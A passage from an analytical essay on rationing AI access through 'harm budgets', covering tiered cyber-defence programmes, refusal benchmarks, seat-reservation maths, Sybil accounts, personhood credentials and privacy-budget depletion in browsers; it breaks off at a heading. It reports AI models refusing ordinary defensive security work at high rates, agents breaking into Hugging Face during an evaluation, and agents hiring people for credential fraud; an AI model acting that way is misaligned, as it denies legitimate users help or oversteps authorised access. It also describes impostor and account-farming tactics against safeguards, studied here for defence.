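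Fortune (2026) reported that only a small group of "alpha testers" had full access at first. OpenAI planned to extend advanced access next through Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, which has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced testing. By the end of November, though, Blue reduced Astra's refusals only for users whose organisation also had approval for Red, according to OpenAI. Everyone else on Blue got the same Astra as the public. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red itself, and GPT-6 Cyber, a model trained for security work, required a separate approval on top of Red.

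The difference between the tiers can be very large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests on an earlier generation of models. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, the same model with Blue access completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members could use, completed 95.0%. Blue therefore adds almost nothing for researchers who need the kind of work that Red is for, but the test does not measure how much Blue helps with ordinary defence.

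Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, but only organisations can apply for Red. OpenAI considers the risk and the applicant's identity, intended use and "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract does not guarantee access. Members may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. Since September, individual members have had to log in with a physical security key.

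If Daybreak blocks a clearly defensive request, the user can send OpenAI's support team the error message and a short description of the task. OpenAI's help page does not describe a way to appeal a rejected application or a procedure for withdrawing access.

### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Fable is for general use and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer of them, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. The first such pair was Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, which it ran with the US government.

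Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
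| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and attests that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access, these include devices that the organisation controls and background checks on staff.

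Red Team applicants must also prove that they do this work. A testing firm can show a professional accreditation, for example. A company with its own testers needs evidence of its security programme, confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and proof of the team's experience. Anthropic prefers links it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

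Even for approved users, Anthropic bans some uses in all three tiers, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage. It may narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its "sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies.

A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days. Shortly before the new tiers were introduced, Anthropic told an approved user by email that its team would review individual refusals reported through a form as suspected mistakes (email hosted by Fintable, 2026). Neither company's rules provide for an appeal to an outside body.

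### Priority without a ceiling

The caps of 75 and 25 limit the number of users, each of whom can send many requests. Some subscribers also have a single weekly allowance for Mythos and Fable, but it rations computing power, and subscribers can pay to continue after it runs out.

Without a shared total, one member's use doesn't reduce what the others can use, so the usual depletion attack doesn't work. But checking each member separately can't limit the total risk, which grows with each approval. OpenAI has said that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

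Anthropic warns that Red Team reviews are taking longer than usual because of high demand. An attacker could therefore use up reviewers' time and delay real defenders by submitting many plausible applications, even if Anthropic eventually rejected them all.

### What everyone else loses

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Leading AI models refused to help Hugging Face with critical defensive work during its response, so it switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* that Daybreak Blue fixes this gap. But Daybreak Blue helps only those who have approval before an attack begins or can get it quickly.

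The benchmark *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) measured how often ten models refuse such work. It used 430 tasks from known software flaws and security competitions. For each task, it asked a model to explain the flaw, produce a proof of concept and produce a full exploit, each in a new session, for a total of 1,290 requests per model.

Three security experts rated each proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how much it would help an attacker. Saebo and colleagues counted a rating of 1 or 2 as lower risk, which covered 157 of the 430 proofs of concept. They treated these and all 430 explanations as safe (587 requests) and the other 703 requests as risky.

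Five of the seven closed models, which users can reach only through the provider, refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including all 157 lower-risk proofs of concept. Overall, they refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. These results probably apply to ordinary accounts, since they match what OpenAI and Anthropic block for the public.

Whether this is too cautious depends on where the line belongs. An operator who considers every proof of concept too risky would find almost nothing wrong with Astra, which refused only five of the 430 requests for explanations. Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to defend that way, because its 62% refusal rate means it also refused nearly half of those requests. The experts did not always agree on the line. Pairs of ratings matched exactly only 52.5% of the time, though 82.4% of pairs fell on the same side of the boundary between lower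 and higher risk.

The other two closed models allowed some requests for proofs of concept but were poor at distinguishing lower-risk requests from higher-risk ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the lower-risk requests and 13% of the higher-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk requests (93%) than the higher-risk ones (76%). A harm budget would need to deduct an amount for each request, and safeguards like these could not set that amount reliably.

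For the closed models, 99.5% of refusals came from the provider's filters or from the provider switching the user to another model, rather than from the model itself declining. A company can relax a filter for approved users without training a new model, so tiered access takes little extra work.

The three open-weight models refused at most 10 of the 1,290 requests. They succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check automatically. Both the public and attackers can therefore use these models to get some of the help that the closed models withhold.

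### How much to reserve for high-value users

A company that did set a total budget could reserve part of it for defenders and let everyone else use the rest. Airlines have a similar problem with seats, because holiday travellers tend to book early at low fares while business travellers book late at high ones. In 1972 Kenneth Littlewood of the British airline BOAC proposed a rule for how many seats to hold back. In terms of a harm budget, the operator reserves y units, where

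P(D > y) = v_low / v_high.

D is the number of units that high-value users will want, and P(D > y) is the chance that they will want more than y. A unit is worth v_low to an ordinary user and v_high to a high-value one.

Suppose a service has 100 units a month. A unit is worth 5 when a hospital's security team uses it and 1 when anyone else does, so the ratio is 0.2. Security teams want 30 units a month on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and their demand follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The operator can then consider the reserve one unit at a time:

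| Size of reserve | Chance that security teams want more | Expected value of holding one more unit | Value of releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 84% | 4.2 | 1 |
| 30 | 50% | 2.5 | 1 |
| 38 | 21% | 1.1 | 1 |
| 45 | 7% | 0.3 | 1 |

The two values are equal at about 38 units, so the operator reserves 38 and releases 62. Security teams will want more than the reserve in about one month in five. In an average month, they will leave about 9 of the reserved units unused.

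The reserve is not very sensitive to the exact values. If a unit were worth 20 to security teams instead of 5, the operator would reserve 46, compared with 30 if it were worth only 2. So people who disagree a good deal about how much more a defender's work is worth might still accept similar reserves, provided they agree on who counts as a defender.

The rule assumes that all the ordinary requests arrive before the high-value ones. On an AI service both kinds arrive throughout the month, so the operator would have to shrink the reserve gradually. Halfway through, when the expected remaining high-value demand is 15 units, the same calculation gives a reserve of about 21 units if demand in the two halves is independent.

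The operator also has to know the pattern of demand, which may not follow a bell curve. When someone discloses a flaw in widely used software, many security teams need help in the same week. In the example, monthly demand is expected to exceed 60 units about once in 60 years, but one bad flaw could push it that high.

The rule assumes that there are only two classes of user, that each class has a fixed value, and that every request uses one unit of budget. If requests use different amounts, the operator has to compare value per unit of budget, as the DPack scheduler does for privacy budgets. The rule also assumes that ordinary users won't pose as hospital security teams after the operator turns them away.

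OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the figures needed to apply this rule. For the most advanced requests, they in effect reserve everything for approved users. In the example, security teams would almost never want all 100 units, so reserving everything would make sense only if public use did at least as much harm as good. That is plausible for full exploits but much less obvious for the 157 proofs of concept that the experts judged to be of limited use to an attacker.

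### Defenders first

OpenAI argues that attackers will soon use AI on an unprecedented scale, so trusted defenders should have the best models before that happens. Giving a few defenders early access can also protect people who have none. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser, and The Vanguard USA's report suggests that the fixes protect anyone who installs them.

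The head start may be short. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber skills comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI cautions that open-weight models may take longer to match more recent jumps, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview.

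During those months, the rule helps the defenders on the list but can leave other defenders worse off than the attackers they face. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates. According to The Vanguard USA, some researchers complained that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. This is a good argument for approving more defenders quickly, but a weaker one for opening the strongest models to everyone, since attackers would gain too.

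### Large firms and allied states

The application rules favour established organisations. Individuals can't apply for the upper tiers at either company, however skilled they are, and a large firm is more likely to already have the certificates, controlled devices and background checks. Anthropic offers a route for smaller testing firms, which need at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services and evidence of recent work.

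Volunteers maintain much of the software that large firms rely on. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help these maintainers. OpenAI lets approved partners such as the consulting firm Accenture use its cyber models in products and services for their customers. Small businesses can benefit from these products and services without applying for access, but they then depend on a large supplier that has it.

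An organisation's nationality can also affect whether it gets access. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists other grounds for refusal, including the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible precautions against diversion, but a power company in a country the US government distrusts may be unable to get the best tools to protect its grid, even though an attack on that grid would harm its customers as much as an attack on an American grid would harm Americans.

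### Who ranks the uses

The companies that decide which work is valuable also sell the product. Fortune reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. That gives it a reason to approve large customers, even though a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. A criterion such as strengthening the "broader cybersecurity ecosystem" leaves it plenty of discretion.

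In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (April 2026), the security practitioner Helton wrote that he was blocked when he asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about configuration options in a common piece of programming software. He also complained that Mythos was available only to those "hand-selected by Anthropic".

A public regulator could rank uses instead, as American states can do when they divide an air pollution increment. Companies and environmental groups sued the EPA over the rules for that increment, whereas a researcher whom Anthropic rejects can only apply again. But a regulator would probably take longer than two days, and officials may know less than the companies about what each model can do. If an outside panel heard appeals and published its reasons, the company would still make the first decision, but favouritism would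 be easier to spot.

### Impostors in the valued class

Attackers have a reason to pose as defenders, so a user's claim to be a defender is poor evidence that they are one. Saebo and colleagues tested how five models responded when a sentence stating a legitimate purpose was added to requests. Three hardly changed, one helped with fewer safe requests, and one refused fewer risky ones.

Checking documents before granting access is more reliable, though it attracts identity fraud at sign-up. An approved employee can also turn against their employer, or someone can steal an approved account. Both companies therefore monitor use after approval, and Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data.

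Impostors would also inflate a numerical reserve. Suppose they pose as security teams in the earlier example and want 30 units a month, which doubles average demand to 60. If the standard deviation stays at 10 and the operator doesn't notice, the rule gives a reserve of 68 units. About half of that reserve goes to impostors, and everyone else is left with 32 units instead of 62.

If an operator knew that half of the demand came from impostors but couldn't tell which half, it would have to assign a lower value to each reserved unit. If impostors did neither good nor harm, the average value would fall from 5 to 2.5 and the reserve would fall to about 63 units. If each unit they used did as much harm as a real security team's unit did good, the average value would be zero and the operator should reserve nothing.

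## Fake accounts and proof of a unique person

An attacker who can't pass as a defender may still pose as a hundred ordinary users by running Sybil identities, which are accounts that look independent but are controlled by the same person. Equal shares, quotas and purchase caps apply to accounts, so they limit a person only if that person has one account.

### How many accounts an attack needs

The invented service has a budget of 100 units a month and 200 honest users. If the operator divides the budget equally among all accounts, an attacker who opens m fake ones gets m/(200 + m) of it.

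| Fake accounts | Attacker's part of the budget | Units for each honest user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 200 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1,800 | 90% | 0.05 |

The fake accounts don't have to send any requests, because the operator sets aside a share for each of them. If the operator passes unused shares to other users, the attacker has to send requests to keep its shares.

If requests are all-or-nothing, one fake account can be enough to block every honest user. Suppose 200 honest users share a budget of 100 units equally, and each needs 0.5 units for a short answer, so the budget covers them exactly. With one fake account, each share falls to 100/201, or about 0.498 units, and nobody gets an answer. Equal division is safe only if the shares are comfortably larger than what users need.

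If the budget is rationed first come, first served, with a cap of 1 unit per account, 100 fake accounts can exhaust it, no matter how many honest users there are. Lowering the cap to 0.5 units would double the number of accounts the attacker needs, but an honest user who needs a full unit could no longer get one.

The attacker's cost is the number of accounts multiplied by the price of each. For a budget B, a cap of q units per account and a price p,

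attacker's cost = (B / q) × p.

If the budget is 100 and each account can spend at most 1, an attacker needs 100 accounts to use it up. That costs $10 if accounts are 10 cents each, and $5,000 if they are $50 each.

### What the attacker pays for an account

Operators often raise the price of an account by requiring something scarce, such as a phone number. An attacker may pay less than the operator expects, because one number can verify several accounts. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with prices for Google accounts from 2013 and 2014. A verification code cost 14 cents, while a SIM card cost 14 to 42 cents but could verify at least five accounts. An email address and a solved CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, added about half a cent per account.

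At those prices, 100 accounts cost $14.57 with a separate code for each, but $3.37 to $8.97 with 20 SIM cards. An operator that assumed one number per account would overestimate the cost of the attack by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. Sellers offered ready-made accounts for as little as 8.5 cents, less than the price of one code.

Raising the price of codes would make an honest user who needs one code pay more, without raising costs for an attacker with SIM cards. Limiting accounts per phone works better. If a SIM card costs 42 cents, a limit of three accounts brings its cost to 14 cents per account, the same as a code, so the attacker saves nothing by using SIM cards. The limit doesn't affect people with one account, but it restricts anyone with a good reason to keep several on one phone.

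### Baidu's accounts on the ImageNet server

In 2015 a team at the Chinese technology company Baidu admitted exceeding the submission limit of ImageNet, an image recognition contest. Each team could send its program's answers to a test server for scoring twice a week. ImageNet (2015) reported that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

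The limit protected the test's statistical validity. A team that submits many similar programs can pick the one with the best score, which is partly luck, and can also design its next program around the test. Suppose a test has 10,000 images and every version of a program has a true error rate of 5%. Luck typically moves a version's score by about 0.2 percentage points. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best of 48 will look about 0.5 points better than it is, and the best of 200 about 0.6 points better. So even a team that obeys the limit can gain most of the advantage from luck.

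ImageNet's rule therefore only resembled a harm budget. It limited submissions per week but did not cap the cumulative loss of validity, and submitters kept what they had learned from earlier scores when a new week began.

The ImageNet organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to submit for 12 months. The team apologised. According to the blog post *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal*, the team also argued that the limit applied to each author, which would have allowed its five authors about 260 submissions. Under that reading, any team could get more submissions by adding authors. Baidu held an inquiry and dismissed Ren Wu, who had signed the apology. He told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules.

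### The accounts that copied Claude

The second case was much larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. They collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models, a technique called distillation. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. These are Anthropic's findings about its competitors, though it says other companies corroborated some of them.

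Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic found the networks by comparing accounts for signs such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and very similar prompts. An attacker who only wants to exhaust a budget would be harder to find this way, because they could ask any harmless questions, so their prompts need not be similar.

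Baidu's team wanted better results, and the companies that Anthropic named wanted training data. None of them were trying to deny service to anyone, but the same methods would work for a depletion attack. If each account could spend at most 1 unit, a network of 20,000 accounts could exhaust a budget of 20,000 units.

### Why uniqueness needs an authority

Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why testing accounts fails to detect fake ones when users are strangers who communicate only by messages. The only direct way for two accounts to prove that they are different is to do something together that one user could not do alone. For example, the service might give every account the same minute to solve a puzzle hard enough that one computer can solve only one in that time.

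A computational puzzle used to limit fake accounts must be easy enough for the honest user with the slowest device, such as an old phone. An attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power as that device can therefore pass as 1,000 users. The service also has to test all accounts at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use one computer to solve the puzzles for any number of accounts, one after another.

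Asking existing users to vouch for new ones doesn't prevent fake accounts. If three users must vouch for each new account, three dishonest users can approve any number of fakes. Even an attacker with one ordinary computer can get many fakes accepted if the honest users don't coordinate their tests. With 300 honest users, the attacker can pass the tests of a different group of three under each new name, and end up with 100 accepted identities.

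Douceur concluded that a large system cannot prevent Sybil identities without a central authority that everyone trusts. The exceptions require users to have nearly equal resources and to test one another simultaneously, and he considered these conditions unrealistic.

Douceur's proof concerns networks with no one in charge, whereas an AI company controls its own accounts. But the company still needs evidence that two applicants are different people, and that evidence has to come from someone who has checked. If it uses phone numbers or network addresses, it relies on the organisations that issue them. Douceur warned that a change in how those organisations work can weaken the systems that depend on them.

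He also left open how the authority should check that people are unique. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that the check requires a manual or in-person process, which can be slow and expensive, and that the authority must find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### Fees, deposits and repeated puzzles

An operator without such an authority can make each account more expensive. Suppose a rival company would gain $50,000 if the service were unavailable for a month. An attack needs 100 accounts, so each account would have to cost more than $500 to make the attack unprofitable. The 200 honest users would then pay more than $100,000 in total, twice the rival's gain. If each account can use 1 unit and there are more honest users than units, the honest users pay more in total than the attacker has to, whatever the price.

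A refundable deposit is cheaper for honest users, but also for the attacker. An attacker who deposits $500 on each of 100 accounts and gets the $50,000 back after a month loses only the interest, about $208 at 5% a year. The operator could keep the deposits of proven attackers, but an attack is hard to prove if each fake account asked one harmless question, as an honest user would.

A one-off price also becomes less effective over time. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Identity Creation* that an account bought for K and kept for T periods costs K/T per period. A $12 account kept for a year costs $1 a month. If the budget refills monthly, an attacker can exhaust it every month with the same 100 accounts. A monthly fee keeps the attacker's monthly cost from falling, but it requires a payment system and links accounts to people's finances.

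Maleki and colleagues instead propose that each account complete a new calculation every period. They use a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps must run one after another, so adding processors doesn't speed it up. Anyone can check the result in milliseconds. The calculation depends on the account and on a random number released at the start of the period, and all accounts have the same deadline. An attacker therefore can't share a result between accounts, start early or run the accounts' calculations one at a time.

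Faster processors help attackers much less here than with ordinary puzzles. General-purpose processors give an advantage of 2 to 8 times, compared with 1,000 to 10 million times for puzzles that specialised hardware can split up. An attacker with an 8-times advantage needs about 13 processors to keep 100 accounts active.

Maleki and colleagues put the cost of processor time at less than one cent per account per month, so 100 accounts would cost less than a dollar a month. Their method limits how many accounts an attacker can run at once, since ten million accounts would need more than a million fast processors running at the same time. But it would barely protect a budget of 100 units.

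*Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) replaces the calculation with a task that a person has to solve within a time limit. If one person can solve ten tasks per period, an attacker with 100 accounts needs ten workers, but again can hire them. Porcelli notes in *Clear Human Web* (2026) that by 2010 people were solving CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand, and that programs now solve them too.

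### Why a fixed price does not stop a rich attacker

In *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026), Maleki, Sainz and colleagues argue that the cost of fake identities should rise with time as well as with their number. Money and computing hardware are scarce, but an attacker can acquire them once, divide them among many identities and reuse them, so the cost rises with the number of identities but hardly at all with how long the attacker keeps them. With a one-time fee of $5 each, 100 accounts cost $500 whether the attack lasts a month or ten years. If the $5 were due every month, the same accounts would cost $6,000 a year.

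Even then, the cost rises only in proportion to the number of accounts, so an attacker with enough money can pay it. Douceur noted that computing puzzles still allow "a resourceful attacker" to do serious damage, especially when controlling a small part of a system can harm much more of it. A shared budget has this weakness because the harm from shutting out a hospital could far exceed the cost of 100 accounts.

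Charging a person more for each extra account can't replace proof of uniqueness, because the operator has to know which accounts belong to the same person. If the price started at $1 and rose by $1 with each account, 100 accounts would cost one person $5,050. But an attacker who could pass as 100 different people would pay $1 for each account, or $100 in total.

### One credential for each person

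A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. First, an issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential. Second, the person has a different pseudonym at each service, so that nobody can connect their activity across services, even if the services and the issuer share their records.

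For example, a government could offer each person with a tax number one credential, which they store on their phone. When they join the AI service, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they have a valid credential without revealing it. The service then opens one account under their pseudonym. If they try to open another, the service receives the same pseudonym and refuses.

In the 100-unit example, a lone attacker now gets one account and 1 unit. Using up the budget takes 100 people with credentials. The service can also ban abusers effectively, because they can't return under a new name.

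Adler and colleagues base the idea on two things AI systems can't do. They can't pass as people offline, where an issuer might ask applicants to appear in person, and they can't forge well-designed cryptographic proofs. CAPTCHAs, phone numbers and paid subscriptions lack one or both of these protections.

A credential proves only that its holder is a person, so a hundred people who agree to act together can still exhaust the budget. Each person can also get one credential from every issuer. If the service accepts three issuers and can't tell when one person has used all of them, 34 people could open 100 accounts.

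### Tokens limited by site and period

Porcelli's design uses anonymous tokens instead of permanent accounts. It relies on the digital identity wallets that European Union countries must offer by December 2026. Each wallet holds identification data issued by the state, and works as follows:

1. Once per period, the person's browser asks an issuer for tokens. The wallet proves to the issuer that it holds valid identification data.
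2. The issuer signs up to k tokens without seeing them, much as someone could sign a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper.
3. The browser spends one token to start a session at a website.
4. The website checks the issuer's signature and rejects any token it has already received.
5. At the end of the period the issuer changes its signing key, and all unused tokens expire.

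The website learns that a person is behind the session, but not who. It can't tell whether two sessions belong to the same person. A person can start at most k sessions per period at any one site with tokens from one issuer, and the site can limit the number of requests in each session.

The larger k is, the fewer people it takes to exhaust a harm budget. Because people use the same stock of tokens at every site, Porcelli expects issuers to set k well above what ordinary reading requires. If k is 30 and each session can use 1 unit, four people can exhaust a budget of 100. The service can't impose a stricter limit per person, because it can't tell which tokens came from whom.

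A dishonest website could also exploit the design, because a site that receives a stored token can spend it at any other site that accepts tokens from the same issuer. A popular website could collect tokens from 100 visitors and use them to exhaust the AI service's budget without the visitors' knowledge. Porcelli's design includes tokens that work at only one site, which would prevent this. With these tokens, the browser has to request one when the person first visits each site, which reveals the time of the visit to the issuer.

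The per-person limit does not work yet either. Under the current wallet design, a user can delete the pseudonym that the issuer sees, create another, and collect k more tokens. A person may also have several wallets. European officials think a limit on pseudonyms will be necessary in the long run, but the current design does not support one.

In Porcelli's ideal version, the wallet itself proves that its holder is a person and gives each site one fixed pseudonym per period. This would reduce k to 1 and remove the need for a token issuer. The necessary parts exist only as research or specifications. Existing anonymous tokens, which Apple and the internet company Cloudflare use, prove that a user has a genuine device or has solved a puzzle, so someone with 100 phones could pass as 100 users.

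### Rented credentials

The easiest way to get around a credential requirement is to pay people for their credentials. Idena, a blockchain project, verified its users with tests that everyone took at the same time. Porcelli cites research showing that 23 groups controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022. Organisers ran most of them, and at best paid participants for access to their keys.

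Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25. If renting a credential cost about that much, exhausting the 100-unit budget would cost about $2,500, almost 300 times the $8.50 for 100 of the cheap phone-verified accounts from 2013 and 2014. Unlike a fee, requiring a credential raises the attacker's cost without charging honest users, but $2,500 would still not deter the rival company that stands to gain $50,000.

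With a limit of one identity per site, people who rent out a credential give up their own access for that period. This makes renting less attractive to people who use the service, but those who don't use it lose nothing by renting. Porcelli describes two further deterrents from earlier research. One reveals the owner of a token after too many uses, and the other lets a buyer steal the seller's secret key. Neither is part of any current standard for these tokens.

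### People without documents

Porcelli's system excludes people who have no European identification data or no suitable device. If a service accepts only these tokens, a migrant without papers gets none of the budget, however urgent their need.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers that identify people in different ways, such as government documents, social connections or biometrics. World, a private system that scans people's irises, reports that it has verified about 18 million people. Adding issuers includes more people, but it weakens the limit because each one gives an attacker another possible identity.

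An operator could instead set aside 10 of the 100 units for people without credentials. Attackers could then exhaust those 10 units but not the other 90. However, the people who already have the fewest options would be the easiest to shut out. The operator might also limit the damage without requiring proof of identity, as browser designers have tried to do.

### Privacy and the power of issuers

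Checking passports would be simpler, but the service would then know which named person had asked about an illness or an abusive partner. Personhood credentials and anonymous tokens both avoid this. Tokens hide more, because even a single service can't connect one visit with the next, but this also means the service can't bar an abusive visitor for the rest of the period. The issuer could refuse that person more tokens, but it doesn't see the abuse. For a harm budget, a separate pseudonym at each service is probably the better compromise.

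Neither method hides a user's network address, which can still link visits. Porcelli would use Tor, a network that conceals addresses, to solve this.

Issuers also gain power over who may use the service. A government that revokes someone's identification data stops that person from getting new tokens, although existing tokens still work until the period ends. If the government runs the issuer, it can also see who collects tokens and how often, though not where they spend them.

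A dishonest issuer can break the limit by signing extra tokens or skipping the identity check. It could give one attacker 100 tokens, enough to exhaust the budget of any service that accepts them. Services can stop accepting that issuer once they notice, but Porcelli leaves open who should keep the list of trusted issuers and how quickly they should remove a bad one.

### One person with many agents

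A credential shows that a person vouches for a request, but an AI agent may have written it. Porcelli accepts this and counts the agent's use against the person's limit. This suits a harm budget, because someone who runs 100 agents still gets one share. Sub-agents in a fleet likewise draw on the budget of the agent that created them.

Giving each agent a unique identifier distinguishes it from other agents but does not limit how many agents one person can register. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews technical standards for AI agents on blockchains, several of which register agents under unique identifiers. Of the 13 standards that deal directly with AI agents, only two are final.

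Organisations are harder to fit into a system of one share per person. A hospital's agent might handle requests for 50 doctors. If it counts as one person, each doctor gets a fiftieth of a share. If organisations can claim a share for every employee, they could hire or invent employees to claim more. The operator could require each doctor to authorise the agent with a personal credential, which would give the hospital 50 shares and make inventing staff much harder. But a doctor who had already used their share at home would have none left to contribute at work.

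## Protecting a browser's privacy budget from deliberate exhaustion

A new web standard for measuring how well adverts work gives each browser a privacy budget that any website can draw on. Like the privacy budgets for model training, it is a harm budget in the strict sense. Browser makers have to guard against depletion attacks because one company can register as many websites as it likes. Requiring proof of a unique person does not stop such an attack, since the users are real people and the fake identities are websites.

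In *Big Bird*, Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a defence against deliberate exhaustion of a browser's privacy budget. They know of no earlier defence of this kind for privacy budgets. Some of them also designed schedulers that divide a privacy budget among a company's teams, but they could trust the users of those schedulers to follow the rules.

### How a browser reports a sale

A shoe shop that advertises on a news site wants to know how many sales its adverts produce. Advertisers have usually found out by using cookies to track people from site to site. W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), a draft standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, moves this work into the browser:

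1. The news site shows an advert and asks the browser to save a record of it, which stays on the person's device.
2. The person later buys shoes, and the shop asks the browser for a report.
3. The browser looks for saved adverts that match the sale and deducts a charge from its privacy budget.
4. The browser gives the shop an encrypted report that the shop can't read.
5. The shop sends reports from many buyers to an aggregation service. The service adds them up, adds noise and returns only totals, such as the number of sales for each version of the advert.

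The shop gets a report every time. If no advert matches or too little budget remains, the report contains only zeros, and the shop can't tell it from any other. Shops often leave this work to advertising companies, which can request reports too.

The browser keeps a separate budget for each week's adverts. For each report, it deducts the ε that the shop requests, multiplied by the value of the sale and divided by the highest value the shop allows. If the shop requests ε = 0.2 for a $75 sale and allows values up to $150, the browser deducts 0.1. It deducts only from the budgets for weeks in which the person saw a matching advert. This saves a lot of budget, because most people who see an advert never buy, and many buyers never saw one.

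Each week's adverts have their own privacy budget, which never refills. Browsers must let shops look back at least 30 days for adverts that led to a sale, so an attacker who exhausts this week's budget also blocks reports on later sales that result from this week's adverts.

### Why a budget for each site does not protect privacy

The earlier design relied mainly on a separate budget for each site that requests reports. With a budget of 1 unit a week, a site was supposed to learn no more about a person's week than ε = 1 allows. W3C already recognised that sites could get around this limit by pooling what they learned. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that the limit can fail even when sites do not collude.

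One reason is that each site's results affect what other sites can measure later. A news site might sell the same ad space to a shoe shop or a hat shop, depending on how much each bids. Each shop bases its bids on earlier reports, so the hat shop's new data reflects what the shoe shop learned, but the hat shop's budget does not count that information.

The proof uses an extreme case in which several sites each take a noisy measurement of whether a person's record is in the data, and each high result adds another record. Another site then counts all the records. If every site has a budget of 1, then by the paper's formula each measuring site adds about 0.37 to the counting site's privacy loss, so ten of them raise it from 1 to about 4.7. Real advertising is unlikely to leak this much, but a privacy guarantee has to hold in the worst case.

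A limit that several sites share can also leak information. Suppose eight sites share 8 units with a ninth. Each of the eight spends 0.5 on a first question, and another 0.5 on a follow-up only if the first answer is high. If two of them get high answers, they spend 5 units and leave 3. If seven do, they spend 7.5 and leave 0.5. The ninth site then requests 1 unit. If the system refuses, the ninth site can infer that most of the others got high answers, without spending any of its own budget.

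A browser hides its refusals by sending zeros, but the refusals still lower the totals. A shop that expects about 1,000 matched sales and gets 600 can infer that many of its customers' browsers have run out of budget. The shop then learns something about how much other sites have been measuring those customers.

Removing the shared limit would stop this leak but leave nothing to limit collusion. Tholoniat and colleagues instead recommend relying on a global budget, which limits what all sites together can learn from one browser about one week's adverts. Sites can't get around this limit by passing information to each other, because the browser has already counted that information against the global budget.

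### Eight domains and one visit

A global budget is easy to drain if the browser does nothing else to protect it. Suppose the global budget is 8 units, each site can use 1, and an attacker runs a recipe site and registers eight Sybil domains. When someone opens the recipe site, it saves an advert for each domain and then redirects the browser through all eight. Each domain records a made-up sale that matches its advert and requests a report that uses 1 unit, so a single visit uses up the whole budget.

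When that person later buys something from an honest shop, the shop gets only zeros. This also biases the shop's results, because the sale appears unrelated to any advert. The shop might stop advertising on a site that was bringing in customers. It would also struggle to detect the attack, since browsers also send zeros when people have switched the feature off.

The attack can also work without redirects. One page could contain many fake advertising companies, each with its own budget, or the attacker could spread the requests over several visits to make them harder to notice.

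### Why simpler limits fail

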